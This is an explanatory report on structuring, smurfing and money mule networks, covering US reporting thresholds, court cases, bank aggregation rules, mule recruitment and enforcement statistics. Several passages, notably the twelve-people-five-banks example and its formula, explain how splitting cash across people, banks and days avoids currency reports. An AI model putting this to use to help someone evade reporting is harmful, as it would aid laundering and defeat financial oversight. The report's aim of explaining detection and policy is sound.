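# Smurfing and money mule networks: how laundering is divided among many people and banks, how it is detected, and what it suggests about AI agents that divide a task

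## What are structuring, smurfing and money mule networks?

Money laundering means handling criminal proceeds so that they pass for lawful money, or so that investigators cannot trace them to the crime. Launderers often split a sum, or the work of moving it, among many transactions, people and accounts, so that each piece looks too small or too ordinary for a bank to question. Structuring means breaking up transactions to avoid a reporting or record-keeping rule, and one person can do it alone. Smurfing is structuring that several people carry out together, usually over several accounts or banks. A money mule is a person who moves criminal money through an account for someone else, knowingly or not. A mule network is a set of mules who move money for the same controller, the person or group that directs them.

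Textbooks divide laundering into three stages. In placement, the criminal gets the proceeds into the financial system, typically by paying cash into a bank. In layering, he moves the money through a series of accounts, companies or countries until it is hard to trace. In integration, he gets the money back in a form he can explain, such as the profits of a business or the sale of a house. Structuring and smurfing are mainly ways of placing cash, while mules do more of their work in layering. The three stages fit drug dealing, which produces cash, better than online fraud. When a victim pays a fraudster by bank transfer, the money is already in the financial system, so the fraudster doesn't need to place it.

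### The two American reports

Banks in the United States file reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, under the Bank Secrecy Act, a 1970 law that Congress has amended several times. Two of these reports matter here.

A financial institution files a currency transaction report (CTR) when cash transactions by or on behalf of one person total more than $10,000 in a single day, according to FinCEN's review of fiscal year 2025. No suspicion is required, so a restaurant owner who banks $12,000 of weekend takings on a Monday will normally cause a CTR. Only notes and coins that physically change hands count. Wolters Kluwer's *General rule and definitions*, a guide for compliance staff, excludes cheques, wires and electronic transfers. The guide counts separate transactions towards the daily total only if the bank knows they are by or for the same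 person. The institution has 15 days after the transaction to file, under *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

The suspicious activity report (SAR) depends on judgement. Under eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file one when a transaction, or several taken together, involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

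- the money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise money that does;
- the customer has designed the transaction to evade a requirement of the Bank Secrecy Act;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after looking at the facts.

A bank can file a SAR about any kind of payment, including electronic ones. The $5,000 minimum has exceptions. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, there is no minimum when the suspects are the bank's own insiders, and the minimum rises to $25,000 for some violations. The bank must file within 30 days of detecting the relevant facts, or within 60 days if it cannot yet name a suspect. If the laundering is still going on, it must also telephone the authorities immediately. It may not tell anyone involved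 in the transaction that it has filed.

A launderer who keeps his deposits under $10,000 avoids the routine report, but under the second ground on that list, doing so gives the bank a reason to file a SAR, and the bank will not tell him.

Investigators use SARs and CTRs differently. FinCEN gives 464 federal, state and local agencies direct access to its search tool, and they ran 2.52 million searches in fiscal year 2025. Certain federal partners ran another 61 million through their own systems. According to FinCEN's review, 11.7% of the investigations opened that year by criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, so CTRs started about one investigation in a hundred. Yet in two thirds of all the investigations opened, the main subject had a CTR on file. CTRs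 therefore seem mostly to add information to cases that investigators already have.

Australia and Canada require reports of both suspicious activity and cash transactions of 10,000 or more in their own dollars. Canada adds together transactions made within 24 hours when applying this threshold. The United Kingdom does not routinely require reports of large cash transactions and relies on reports of suspicious activity.

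### Has the $10,000 line moved?

The threshold for currency transaction reports (CTRs) has not been raised, although many people in Washington want it to be. PYMNTS still gave it as more than $10,000 in cash when it covered Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's testimony to a House committee on 15 September 2026. Bessent said the Treasury was working on increases tied to how long a bank has known its customer. In July, members of both parties had pressed FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, to raise the threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). FinCEN proposed a rule change on 17 November, but it concerns only how banks identify the people who own their corporate customers, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), and would not change the threshold.

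Bills in both chambers of Congress would triple the figure to $30,000. A House committee reported the House version, U.S. Congress' *H. R. 1799* (2026), in March 2026, and Office of Rep. Loudermilk's *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* gives the new amount. The Senate bill would also raise the $5,000 SAR threshold to $10,000 and have the Treasury adjust the amounts for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025).

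The reporting threshold is much lower along part of the Mexican border. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes a temporary order for currency exchangers, cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar firms in certain ZIP codes of Texas and New Mexico. From 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, they must file CTRs on cash transactions of $1,000 or more. FinCEN is also encouraging them to file SARs on customers who seem to be evading the $1,000 threshold, so it evidently expects some people to structure transactions to stay below the new limit.

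### One person, several people, someone else's account

Suppose a drug dealer has $29,700 in cash. On Monday, Wednesday and Friday he pays $9,900 into his own account. The bank files no CTR because no day's total exceeds $10,000. If he chose the amounts to avoid that report, he has committed structuring. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) writes the manual that American bank examiners use, and its *Appendix G* reproduces the regulation. The regulation covers cash transactions "in any amount", at one or more institutions, on one or more days, if the person conducts them in order to evade the CTR. The money need not come from crime. The penalty in OpenJurist's *31 USC 5324* is a fine, up to five years in prison, or both, with a heavier sentence where the structuring accompanies other crimes.

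Structuring depends on purpose, so the pattern of deposits alone proves little. The FFIEC uses almost the same example, $9,900 on a Monday and $9,900 on a Wednesday, to warn examiners against assuming that such deposits are structuring. The bank should look at the account's history and what it knows of the customer, since a shop with steady takings might make those deposits innocently. FinCEN and the banking regulators repeated the point in October 2025. Under their guidance, as summarised in Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025), a bank need not file a SAR merely because transactions fall at or near $10,000. Wrongly assuming structuring can do customers serious harm. In October 2014, press reports described IRS seizures of people's accounts because of such deposits, without the owners being charged with any crime. The agency afterwards narrowed its practice.

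Now suppose the dealer has $54,000 and is in a hurry. He gives $9,000 each to six acquaintances, who pay it into their own accounts at six different banks on the same afternoon. This is called smurfing. It is faster than spreading deposits over several days, and it is harder for a bank to detect. In the earlier example, one bank held all three deposits and could see the pattern if it looked, whereas here each bank has only a single $9,000 deposit from a customer who may never have made another like it. However, the dealer has to find six people, trust them with the cash and get the money back from them.

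Smurfs can also buy money orders in amounts small enough to avoid identification rules, then pass them to someone else to deposit. The bank that takes the deposit may not see the purchases. The FFIEC lists as warning signs money orders with consecutive numbers and the same handwriting, often with the same small stamp or initials.

The word "smurfing" comes from the comic-book Smurfs, a large group of very small creatures, and a Miami lawyer named Gregory Baldwin is said to have coined it in the 1980s. American police also use it for people who get around limits on cold medicine sales in the same way, buying the permitted quantity at one pharmacy after another to supply a methamphetamine maker who could never buy enough under his own name.

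Money mules work differently. Suppose a fraudster poses as a supplier and persuades a company's bookkeeper to pay a $40,000 invoice into a new account. The account belongs to a student who answered an advertisement for a job in "payment processing". She keeps $2,000 as her commission and sends the other $38,000 the same day, by electronic transfer, to an account she has been told belongs to a client. No cash has moved, so no CTR is due, whatever the amount. She also hasn't split a transaction to avoid a report. She provides a real bank account with an ordinary history, held in her own name, so the victim's payment doesn't lead directly to the fraudster.

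Real schemes involve many such people. In 2010 prosecutors in Manhattan charged 37 defendants in a scheme that used malicious software called Zeus to break into bank accounts. The mules opened accounts under real and false names, received the stolen money, withdrew it and wired it abroad. They helped steal more than $3 million.

### Where the terms overlap

Few sources separate these terms as neatly as the three cases suggest. Bankers often use "smurfing" to mean structuring, and some writers call a money mule a "smurfer". The federal definition of structuring adds to the overlap because it covers a person who acts alone, with others or on their behalf. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), a ruling in reply to an institution that had asked how closely it must watch for structuring, describes two forms. In the first, a customer deposits just under $10,000 on several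 days. In the second, a "customer or customers" spread transactions over one or more days, at one or more branches. Smurfing falls under the second form but is not named separately. One person can also be both a smurf and a mule, for example if she takes a controller's cash and deposits it into her own account in small amounts to avoid a CTR.

Smurfs and mules are still worth distinguishing because they usually try to evade different controls. A smurf tries to stay under a published cash threshold. Most mules today move the proceeds of fraud electronically, where no cash threshold applies. Their controllers worry instead that the bank's monitoring might flag a payment that does not suit the account, or that a victim might notice in time to ask the banks to freeze the money and send it back.

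FinCEN's Rapid Response Program works with police and FinCEN's foreign counterparts to stop stolen funds that have gone abroad. In fiscal year 2025 it received reports of $362.6 million in losses. Its partners froze $182.2 million of that, about half, and returned $95.5 million to victims within the year. Half of the frozen money came from business email compromise, the type of fraud in the invoice example. The figures cover only cases that reached the programme, so they probably overstate an average victim's chance of recovering money. Still, recovery on this scale gives a controller reason to move the money quickly through several mules' accounts.

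### How much of this do banks report?

In fiscal year 2025 FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs. Both totals have risen slowly since 2022, from 4.3 million and 20.6 million. Banks and credit unions filed 2.8 million of the SARs, and money services businesses filed most of the rest.

Filers marked about 1.25 million of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports as structuring, roughly a quarter. They marked 2 million as money laundering, 1.8 million as fraud and 3.2 million as "other suspicious activity". These figures add up to far more than the total because one report can carry several labels. FinCEN's breakdown doesn't list smurfing or mules separately. Smurfing is presumably counted as structuring, and mule accounts are split between fraud and money laundering, so these totals don't show how many mules there are.

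The totals also don't measure crime. A CTR records a large cash transaction, which is nearly always lawful, and a SAR records a bank's suspicion. Some of the 1.25 million structuring reports will concern shopkeepers depositing their regular takings, and several may describe the same customer, while a smurf whose single deposit looked ordinary appears in none of them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation counted 2,795 convictions in fiscal year 2025 among subjects with links to Bank Secrecy Act reports of any kind. That is fewer than the number of SARs FinCEN receives in an average day, but it doesn't give a success rate, because convictions come years after the reports and other agencies also bring cases.

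## Why can no single bank see the whole?

An American bank has to add up only the cash that passes through its own branches in one business day for people it knows are acting for the same person. A bank can follow that rule and still take in a small piece of a launderer's very large sum without filing a report.

### What a bank has to add together

Aggregation means adding up separate transactions and comparing the total with a limit. For CTRs, eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a bank to combine cash transactions if it "has knowledge that they are by or on behalf of any person".

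All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. If a man deposits $6,000 at a bank's Tampa branch and $6,000 at its Orlando branch, the bank has a $12,000 transaction to report, provided it knows he made both deposits. If he takes the second $6,000 to a different bank, neither bank has anything to report.

Banks total a customer's cash transactions separately for each business day. Money deposited at night or over a weekend counts towards the next business day, so a shopkeeper's night-safe deposits on Friday, Saturday and Sunday count as a single Monday deposit. The Office of Regulatory Activities' 1989 bulletin *Treasury Clarifies Currency Reporting Rules and Defines "Structuring"* told savings institutions that they didn't need to build systems to catch sums that pass $10,000 only over several days. In *United States v. Casey Lee*, a man named Paul took advantage of the daily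 limit on totalling by exchanging a $74,500 cheque for eight smaller ones and cashing them over a series of days so that the banks would not aggregate them.

The bank also totals cash in and cash out separately. Someone who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day hasn't passed the limit in either direction.

The words "by or on behalf of" let the bank connect transactions through either the person who hands over the cash or the person whose money it is. BankersOnline's *CTR Required for Deposit In Business & Joint?* (2012), a question-and-answer page for bank staff, describes a married couple who deposit $11,000 in cash in one day. The wife puts $4,000 into their joint account and the husband puts $7,000 into a business account. If the business is a separate legal entity, the bank doesn't have to file a CTR, because different people made the deposits for different owners. Companies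 complicate the test further. FinCEN ruled on an individual who owned three incorporated businesses and habitually used money from one business's account to pay the others' expenses, and it later had to issue more guidance on the subject.

The remaining condition is knowledge. NASD's *Treasury Department Adopts Changes to the Requirements Concerning Financial Recordkeeping and Reporting* (1987), a notice from a securities dealers' association to its members, reprints the Treasury's explanation of the term. A bank knows whatever its partners, directors, officers and employees know, and whatever its existing systems can add up. If it suspects structuring and deliberately avoids asking, the law treats it as knowing. The Treasury did not require banks to buy systems that could aggregate better. The casino rule, in CustomsMobile's *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, includes a definition of knowledge, which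 the bank rule lacks, and that definition covers what an employee learns from examining the casino's books and logs.

So a bank must act on a connection it knows about, but the rule does little to help it find one. This report calls that step linking, which means establishing that separate people act for the same controller. In 1989 the Treasury recommended that tellers ask every customer whether the transaction was for someone else. A bank could rely on the answer unless it knew the answer was wrong, so when a smurf said the money was his own, the teller normally had no reason to combine his transaction with anyone else's.

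### Twelve people, five banks, two days

Suppose a controller divides $900,000 in cash among twelve people. On Monday each of them deposits $7,500 at each of five banks, and on Tuesday they do it again, for a total of 120 deposits. No bank files a CTR, because none has taken more than $7,500 from any one person in a day.

What a day's deposits add up to depends on which records someone can put together:

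| Deposits combined | Total for one day |
|---|---|
| One person at one bank | $7,500 |
| All twelve people at one bank | $90,000 |
| One person at all five banks | $37,500 |
| All twelve people at all five banks | $450,000 |

Every total except the smallest is well over $10,000. The scheme therefore works only if no one links the people or combines the banks' records, since either step would reveal a reportable sum.

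The law treats these failures differently. If a teller learned that the twelve were all working for one man, the existing rule would require her bank to file a CTR on $90,000. But if a bank learned that one of its customers had also deposited $7,500 at each of four other banks that day, it would still owe no CTR, because the rule counts only cash that the bank itself handled. To produce a CTR on the full $37,500, someone would have to pool the banks' records, and the rule would have to count cash across banks.

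### How the duty came to end at the bank's own branches

In 1979 a Federal Reserve study of cash flows found that Florida had a cash surplus of $5.5 billion while the rest of the country had a deficit. The obvious explanation was cocaine. The Federal Reserve could see the surplus only because it could total the cash for a whole state, but a state total can't identify a depositor. Late that year federal agencies formed Operation Greenback, a Miami task force of Treasury and Justice Department investigators who searched currency transaction reports for violations. By the end of October 1982 its work had led to 125 arrests.

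Smurfing accounted for only part of the surplus. Some launderers had help from a bank, and the Great American Bank of Dade County pleaded guilty in 1984 in a case involving $94 million. Others, such as Alberto Barrera Duran, nicknamed "Papa Smurf", bought money orders and cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. (A cashier's cheque is one that a bank draws on its own funds, so sellers accept it almost like cash.) Prosecutors charged Barrera and 13 others in 1984, and about half of them, including Barrera, fled to Colombia.

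Prosecutors had difficulty convicting people like Barrera because no statute made it a crime to split a transaction. The 1970 Act put the duty to report on banks. To convict a customer, the government usually argued that he had caused a bank to fail in that duty or had concealed a material fact from the authorities. Both arguments were much easier to make if at least one bank had been required to file a report.

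Two cases from the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, show where this led. In 1983 the court upheld the conviction of a man named Tobon, who had gone with a helper to ten financial institutions. At each one, the two bought separate cashier's cheques at almost the same moment, together worth about $18,000. The court held that the helper was acting for Tobon, so each pair of cheques was one transaction and each institution should have filed a report.

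Douglas Denemark, by contrast, acted alone. In June 1983 he agreed to buy a house in Tampa for $155,000 and brought a briefcase full of cash to the closing, but the title company wouldn't take it. A bank told him it would have to report any exchange above $10,000, so he bought cashier's cheques for $9,900 each at about 14 institutions, apparently under several names. A trial judge found him guilty. On appeal, Judge Tuttle (1986) reversed the conviction in *United States of America v. Douglas A. Denemark* because none of the banks had handled a transaction it was required to report.

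Denemark hid roughly as much money as Tobon, and for the same reason. Their cases differed legally because Tobon split sums between people inside each bank, while Denemark split his between banks.

Two months later the same court had to decide what counted as one bank. Francis Giancola and Charles Pifer had bought $88,740 of cashier's cheques over two days in 1983, then $179,122 of money orders from 32 banks or branches over two days in 1984. The Treasury's regulation at the time defined each branch as a financial institution, and the men argued that they had not exceeded the limit at any branch. Tuttle (1986), in *United States of America v. Francis Martin Giancola and Charles A. Pifer*, rejected this. The statute referred to "a bank", so purchases on the same day at several branches of one bank counted as a single reportable transaction. Judge Hill dissented. He agreed that the government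 ought to know about large cash dealings, but thought the regulation too unclear to justify sending anyone to prison, because acting against the government's wishes is not in itself a crime.

Other courts went further than Hill. The First Circuit (1985) held that a customer broke no law by buying three cheques from one bank on one day for more than $25,000 in total, then nine more over the next few weeks for $75,000. By April 1988, when the Department of Justice filed its brief in *Carlos Lafaurie v. United States of America*, the government could cite decisions in its favour from the Second, Fourth, Tenth and Eleventh Circuits and against it from the First, Seventh, Eighth and Ninth, so whether a smurf had committed a crime depended partly on where he lived.

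Congress had already dealt with the customer's side of the problem by creating the offence of structuring in October 1986. According to the Department of Justice's *Structuring*, the offence took effect on 27 January 1987. The Senate's report on an earlier version of the bill named the Denemark decision among those the bill was meant to undo. The offence applies "without regard to whether an individual transaction is, itself, reportable". The Supreme Court weakened the law in 1994 by holding in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that the government must prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year.

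Before April 1987, the instruction for banks to treat several transactions by or for one person in a day as one, if they were aware of them, appeared only on the CTR form. Courts generally wouldn't enforce it, according to *Money Laundering* (1990), because neither the statute nor the regulations required banks to aggregate transactions. The Treasury therefore moved the instruction into the regulations. Its package of changes drew more than 300 comments, and most commenters worried about this part, chiefly about what "aware" meant and whether they would have to buy new systems. In response, the Treasury changed "is aware" to "has knowledge", as NASD told its members.

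Since the two reforms, a customer can commit structuring across any number of banks and days, but each bank still has to add up only the transactions a customer makes there in one day. If Denemark repeated his purchases today, he could go to prison even though none of the banks would have to file a CTR.

### Banks read the rule differently

Linking related transactions is difficult even within one bank. For *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, interviewed 13 deposit-taking institutions and 11 industry groups. Many described aggregating transactions as a serious challenge, and some found the rules unclear.

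Much of the difficulty comes from the "conductor", the person who hands over the cash, who may not be a customer of the bank. A teller who takes $4,000 from a stranger in the morning can't know whether he will come back in the afternoon with $7,000. If she didn't record his details the first time, the bank may be unable to connect the two visits. Some banks record the conductor on every cash transaction. One large bank starts at $500 because it thinks the aggregation rule requires this, and its staff complained that most of what they collect never leads to a currency transaction report (CTR). Three other large banks interpret the same rule differently and don't record conductors below $10,000.

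FinCEN's guidance allows the last approach. A bank may tick a box marked "aggregate transactions" instead of naming the people who made the transactions if it identified none of them, every transaction was below $10,000, and at least one took place at a teller's window. Such a bank can still total the cash going into each customer's account, but it is much less likely to notice one courier paying into several customers' accounts.

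Two banks suggested to GAO that FinCEN stop requiring aggregation by conductor, the person who makes the deposit, and require it only by beneficiary, the person for whom the money is deposited. This would save much work, but banks would no longer have to add up the deposits that one courier makes for different people. Investigators do not always want more aggregation, either. One large bank described CTRs with more than 750 parties, and officials from two federal bodies said that large consolidated reports can mix unrelated transactions and obscure the trail of money. GAO recommended that FinCEN simplify and clarify the requirements, and FinCEN agreed.

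GAO's interviews with 13 institutions show that the same deposits, made in one afternoon, could lead to a CTR at one large bank and none at another. GAO chose the institutions to cover different sizes and types, so the interviews can't show how many banks follow each interpretation.

### What would a lower limit do?

An obvious response to the $900,000 example is to lower the $10,000 limit. To see what this would achieve, call the limit L. One person can deposit at most L at one bank in one day without causing a CTR. With N people, B banks and T days, the most that can escape is therefore

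N × B × T × L.

In the example this comes to 12 × 5 × 2 × $10,000, or $1.2 million, so the controller could have moved another $300,000. Moving a sum M requires at least M ÷ L combinations of a person, a bank and a day, which is 90 for $900,000 and a $10,000 limit.

Cutting the limit to $3,000 raises the minimum number of deposits to 300. The same twelve people could make these deposits at the same five banks in five days instead of two, or the controller could find 18 more people and still finish in two. A lower limit makes the scheme slower or larger, but no limit above zero makes it impossible. Raising the limit reduces the number of deposits needed. GAO calculated that the $10,000 limit, which the Treasury set in 1972, would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. At that level, 13 deposits would be enough.

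Linking and joining have a much larger effect, because each removes a factor from the formula. If every bank could link all twelve people, N would drop to one and the most that could go unreported would fall from $1.2 million to $100,000. If the banks could instead add up each person's deposits across all five institutions, B would drop to one and the maximum would be $240,000. With both, the maximum would be $20,000, or $10,000 a day, and recruiting more people would not raise it.

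The formula assumes that each bank recognises a returning customer. If a bank doesn't, N counts names rather than people, and one person with several false names can take the place of several smurfs. That's one reason the government requires identity checks at a lower amount than it requires reports. Under the Treasury Department's *Amendments to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (1994), a bank must verify the identity of anyone who buys a cashier's cheque, money order or traveller's cheque with $3,000 or more in cash.

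A lower reporting limit would also mostly affect people who aren't laundering money. Banks and other institutions filed about 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. GAO found that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's search portal in that time. Some agencies also use copies on their own systems, so the full share is higher, but most CTRs go unread. If the limit had risen with inflation, at least 90% fewer CTRs would have been filed each year.

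Making a launderer use more deposits still has some value. Many of the law enforcement officials GAO interviewed argued that CTRs push criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect by other means, above all through SARs about structuring. Suppose each deposit has a 1% chance of making somebody at the bank suspicious enough to file a SAR. The chance that all 120 deposits in the example pass without one is 0.99 to the power of 120, or about 30%. With 300 deposits it falls to about 5%. The 1% is invented, and the calculation treats each deposit as an independent risk. It probably also overstates the benefit of the lower limit, because a $3,000 deposit looks more ordinary than a $7,500 one and on its own falls below the $5,000 minimum for a mandatory SAR.

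### Why suspicion helps, and what FinCEN still can't see

Banks reported suspected structuring before SARs existed. The 1989 bulletin from the Office of Regulatory Activities told savings institutions to report it to local Internal Revenue Service criminal investigators and to fill in a separate referral form. In 1992 Congress authorised a general duty to report suspicious transactions, and FinCEN's *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations; Requirement To Report Suspicious Transactions* (1996) imposed it on banks.

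A bank can file a SAR even if no daily total exceeds $10,000, and one SAR can cover deposits made on different days or by different people. In the $900,000 example, an employee might notice the same twelve people each depositing exactly $7,500 on both Monday and Tuesday. Her bank could then report all $180,000 it had received, even if she had no idea who the controller was.

A bank normally files a suspicious activity report (SAR) only after someone there becomes suspicious, and the report covers only what that bank knows. Equal deposits at one branch might stand out, but unequal deposits across twelve branches probably wouldn't, and a single $7,500 deposit could easily come from selling a car. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks share information about suspected laundering, but this too normally begins with one of them suspecting something.

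When several banks each report the part they see, investigators can uncover the larger scheme. FinCEN's *SAR Filings Lead to Investigation Involving Black Market Peso Exchange* describes a case that began when one New York bank reported deposits structured to avoid CTRs. Banks in the area filed more than 80 SARs, which identified over 179 deposits just under $10,000, or only about two per report. Together, the reports helped the FBI and other agencies uncover a scheme in which Colombian drug money paid for goods that suppliers then shipped to Colombia. The authorities arrested ten people, but the main subject fled abroad.

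FinCEN can join records in this way because it receives reports from every bank. An investigator who searches for a name can find what a bank in Queens and a bank in New Jersey have each reported about the same person. But banks don't file a report on a $7,500 deposit that worried nobody, so FinCEN has no record of it to join.

An investigator needs a suspect's name before he can ask that person's banks for records and rebuild the scheme from them. If all five banks in the example found nothing odd, FinCEN would have no report on any of the 120 deposits. If one bank grew suspicious of one depositor, FinCEN would learn about $15,000, and the records of the other $885,000 would stay in the banks' own files.

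## How does a mule network work, and what limits its size?

Besides a controller and mules, a mule network needs recruiters, who find people who have bank accounts or can open them. It may also need collectors, who pick up cash from victims, drug dealers or mules who have withdrawn it, and carry it to the next person. In a small scheme, one person may do several of these jobs.

The controller in the $900,000 example had twelve reliable depositors from the start. A real controller has to find such people, pay them, trust them with his money and replace them when banks close their accounts.

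### Who does what?

In April 2025, Romanian authorities, with French and British help, broke up a group that had recruited hundreds of mules, according to Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors. The fraudsters made an estimated profit of at least €3 million, mainly by sending fake business emails. If they had 300 mules, they made about €10,000 in profit per mule, so a group like this has to keep recruiting to grow.

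Much of the recruiting happens on social media. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* lists job scams, business opportunities and offers to overpay for items on online marketplaces. In an overpayment scheme, the buyer typically sends too much and asks the seller to forward the difference. A seller who agrees becomes a mule, perhaps believing she is correcting a mistake.

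A collector may know very little about the people he works for. Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) describes a courier born in 1959 whom Latvian police detained in October 2026. Police said he had collected cash from fraud victims for an organised group. A member of the group gave him delivery addresses by phone or through messaging apps, and he also carried money abroad. He said he had been offered a job at a foreign company and had never met his employer. If that is true, he could give the police addresses and phone numbers but not the name of the person in charge.

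Other groups supervise their mules closely. The Brussels Times' *Spain arrests dozen suspects in scheme abusing Ukrainian refugee women* describes a group that brought women from war-damaged parts of Ukraine to Spain, where they had temporary protection. Members went with the women to open bank accounts, sent them home soon afterwards and used the accounts to get credit cards for online gambling. The group used the women's identities but automated its betting. Police arrested 12 suspects, identified 55 victims, traced or blocked 153 accounts in 11 countries, and seized 500 SIM cards and 22 bots.

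### What does the mule know?

A deceived mule believes a false explanation. She knows her instructions and the account she sends money to, but she doesn't know that anyone has committed a crime. The student who "processed payments" in the earlier example was deceived, and so was the Latvian courier if he told the truth.

Other mules avoid asking why someone needs their accounts. A woman who lends her account to an acquaintance for a fee knows that the money isn't hers and that he would rather not use his own account, so she could guess the reason.

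A complicit mule knows that the money is criminal and helps to hide it. In the Zeus case, for example, complicit mules opened accounts under false names. A complicit mule may know how other mules work without ever having met the controller.

A deceived mule is useful to the controller because she can reveal little, but she may answer the bank's questions honestly or call the police when something seems wrong. A complicit mule will lie to the bank, but she can also demand more money, steal what passes through her account or trade what she knows for a lighter sentence.

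The women in the Spanish case don't fit any of these descriptions well. Investigators said the suspects controlled them, so how much they knew may have made little difference to what they did.

### How many mules do police and banks find?

Europol, the EU's police agency, ran a yearly operation, the European Money Mule Action, with police forces and banks. The most recent results appear to be for 2023, reported in the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. The table compares them with the federation's figures for 2021 and 2022.

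| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters identified | People arrested | Mules per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 57 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 39 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 23 |

These are counts of people whom police in about 25 countries identified during a few months of each year. They depend on how hard the police looked, so they can't show whether muling became more or less common. The ratio in the last column overstates the size of a typical crew, because police can find a mule from a bank record without learning who recruited her.

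In 2023 more than 2,800 banks and other financial institutions took part in an action against money mules, and police opened 4,659 investigations, according to *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023), a notice from the Spanish banking association AEB. CEPOL's *EMPACT 2025 Results*, a summary of joint EU police operations, lists no mule action for 2025. It does include an operation against a group, mostly Ukrainians, that carried cash and provided underground banking for other criminals. Police made 28 arrests in that operation over 2024 and 2025.

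The British figures instead count cases that banks and other members of Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation, file to a shared National Fraud Database. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* reports more than 13,000 cases linked to muling in the first half of 2026, up 69% on the first half of 2025. They made up 30% of all cases in which the genuine holder misused an account or product. People under 30 accounted for 57% of the mule cases, and people under 21 for 17%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*.

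That 69% probably overstates the growth in muling. Infosecurity Magazine attributes part of the increase to better detection and to a new filing reason for mules that Cifas introduced in 2025. The starting point was also low. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reported that filings had fallen by 17% in the first half of 2025.

A rise of 69% to 13,000 implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas reports more than 22,000 cases under the new category for all of 2025. If both figures count the same thing, members filed about 14,300 cases in the second half of 2025, slightly more than in the first half of 2026. Cases would then have jumped soon after the new category appeared and not grown since.

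Firms reported more than 39,000 accounts linked to mule activity in 2022, according to *Proceeds of fraud*, from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. That is higher than any of the later figures, but it predates the new category, so the difference doesn't show that muling has fallen by almost half.

### The Chinese networks in FinCEN's reports

FinCEN's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, published in August 2025, covers a much larger business. It analyses 137,153 reports that 1,038 financial institutions filed from 2020 to 2024. The reports described about $312 billion of suspicious activity, and banks and credit unions filed 85% of them.

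The networks serve two groups of customers. Mexican cartels have cash dollars in American cities and want their value in Mexico. Some people in China want dollars abroad, but Chinese rules let each person transfer only $50,000 a year out of the country. A network takes the cartel's cash in the United States, sells those dollars to the Chinese buyers and arranges a matching payment to the cartel elsewhere. Much of the money can change owners without crossing a border.

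The networks need mules because someone usually has to deposit the cash in a bank before a buyer can use the dollars for a house or tuition fees. Cash deposits were the most common suspicious activity in the dataset. They appeared in 46,360 reports worth more than $33 billion, which is a third of the reports but about a tenth of the dollars. Banks described both structured deposits and large ones made openly, but FinCEN doesn't say how many were structured. The large deposits often stood out because the customer had a low-paid job or no visible income.

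Sometimes a customer deposited cash at one bank, bought a cashier's cheque the same day and paid the cheque into another bank, so only the first bank handled any cash.

About one report in seven (20,282) mentioned people who said they were Chinese students. FinCEN believes that some students lend their accounts to a network for a fee based on how much money goes through them. That gives a student a reason to open accounts at several banks. In one case, twelve institutions filed 34 reports on the same person, covering more than $81 million of suspicious activity. Fifteen of the reports described the person as a student, and together named four different California colleges. The record runs from 2015 to 2024, so filing reports evidently didn't end the activity quickly.

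A single institution reported a suspected network of thousands of people, in which Chinese nationals used credit cards to buy electronics and gift cards in bulk. Between 2019 and 2024, they made more than seven million charges totaling over $6 billion, or roughly $860 per charge. Electronics companies told the buyers what to purchase and where to send it, then repaid them plus a service fee.

The $312 billion isn't an estimate of money laundered. FinCEN warns that reports can include attempted transactions, lawful activity, money coming in and going out, transfers between accounts and updates to earlier reports. If a mule deposits $50,000, moves it to a second account and wires it abroad, the same money could appear three times. The median report was about $86,000 and the average was $2.3 million, so a small number of very large reports make up much of the total.

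The way FinCEN chose the reports matters more. It searched for subjects with Chinese passports and for keywords that suggested these networks, then removed false positives. This can't show whether the networks rely mainly on Chinese nationals, because it leaves out mules of other nationalities. It can also include people who aren't laundering money. For example, a family in China may break the currency limit to buy their daughter a flat with lawful savings, and their transfers can look much like a network's.

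### Da Ying Sze and TD Bank

Da Ying Sze pleaded guilty in 2022 to coordinating a $653 million laundering conspiracy, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and bribing bank employees, according to RLS Media. More than $470 million went through TD Bank between January 2018 and February 2021, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. The other $180 million or so presumably went through other institutions. Sze's network deposited large amounts of cash into nominee accounts, which are held in the names of people who don't control the money.

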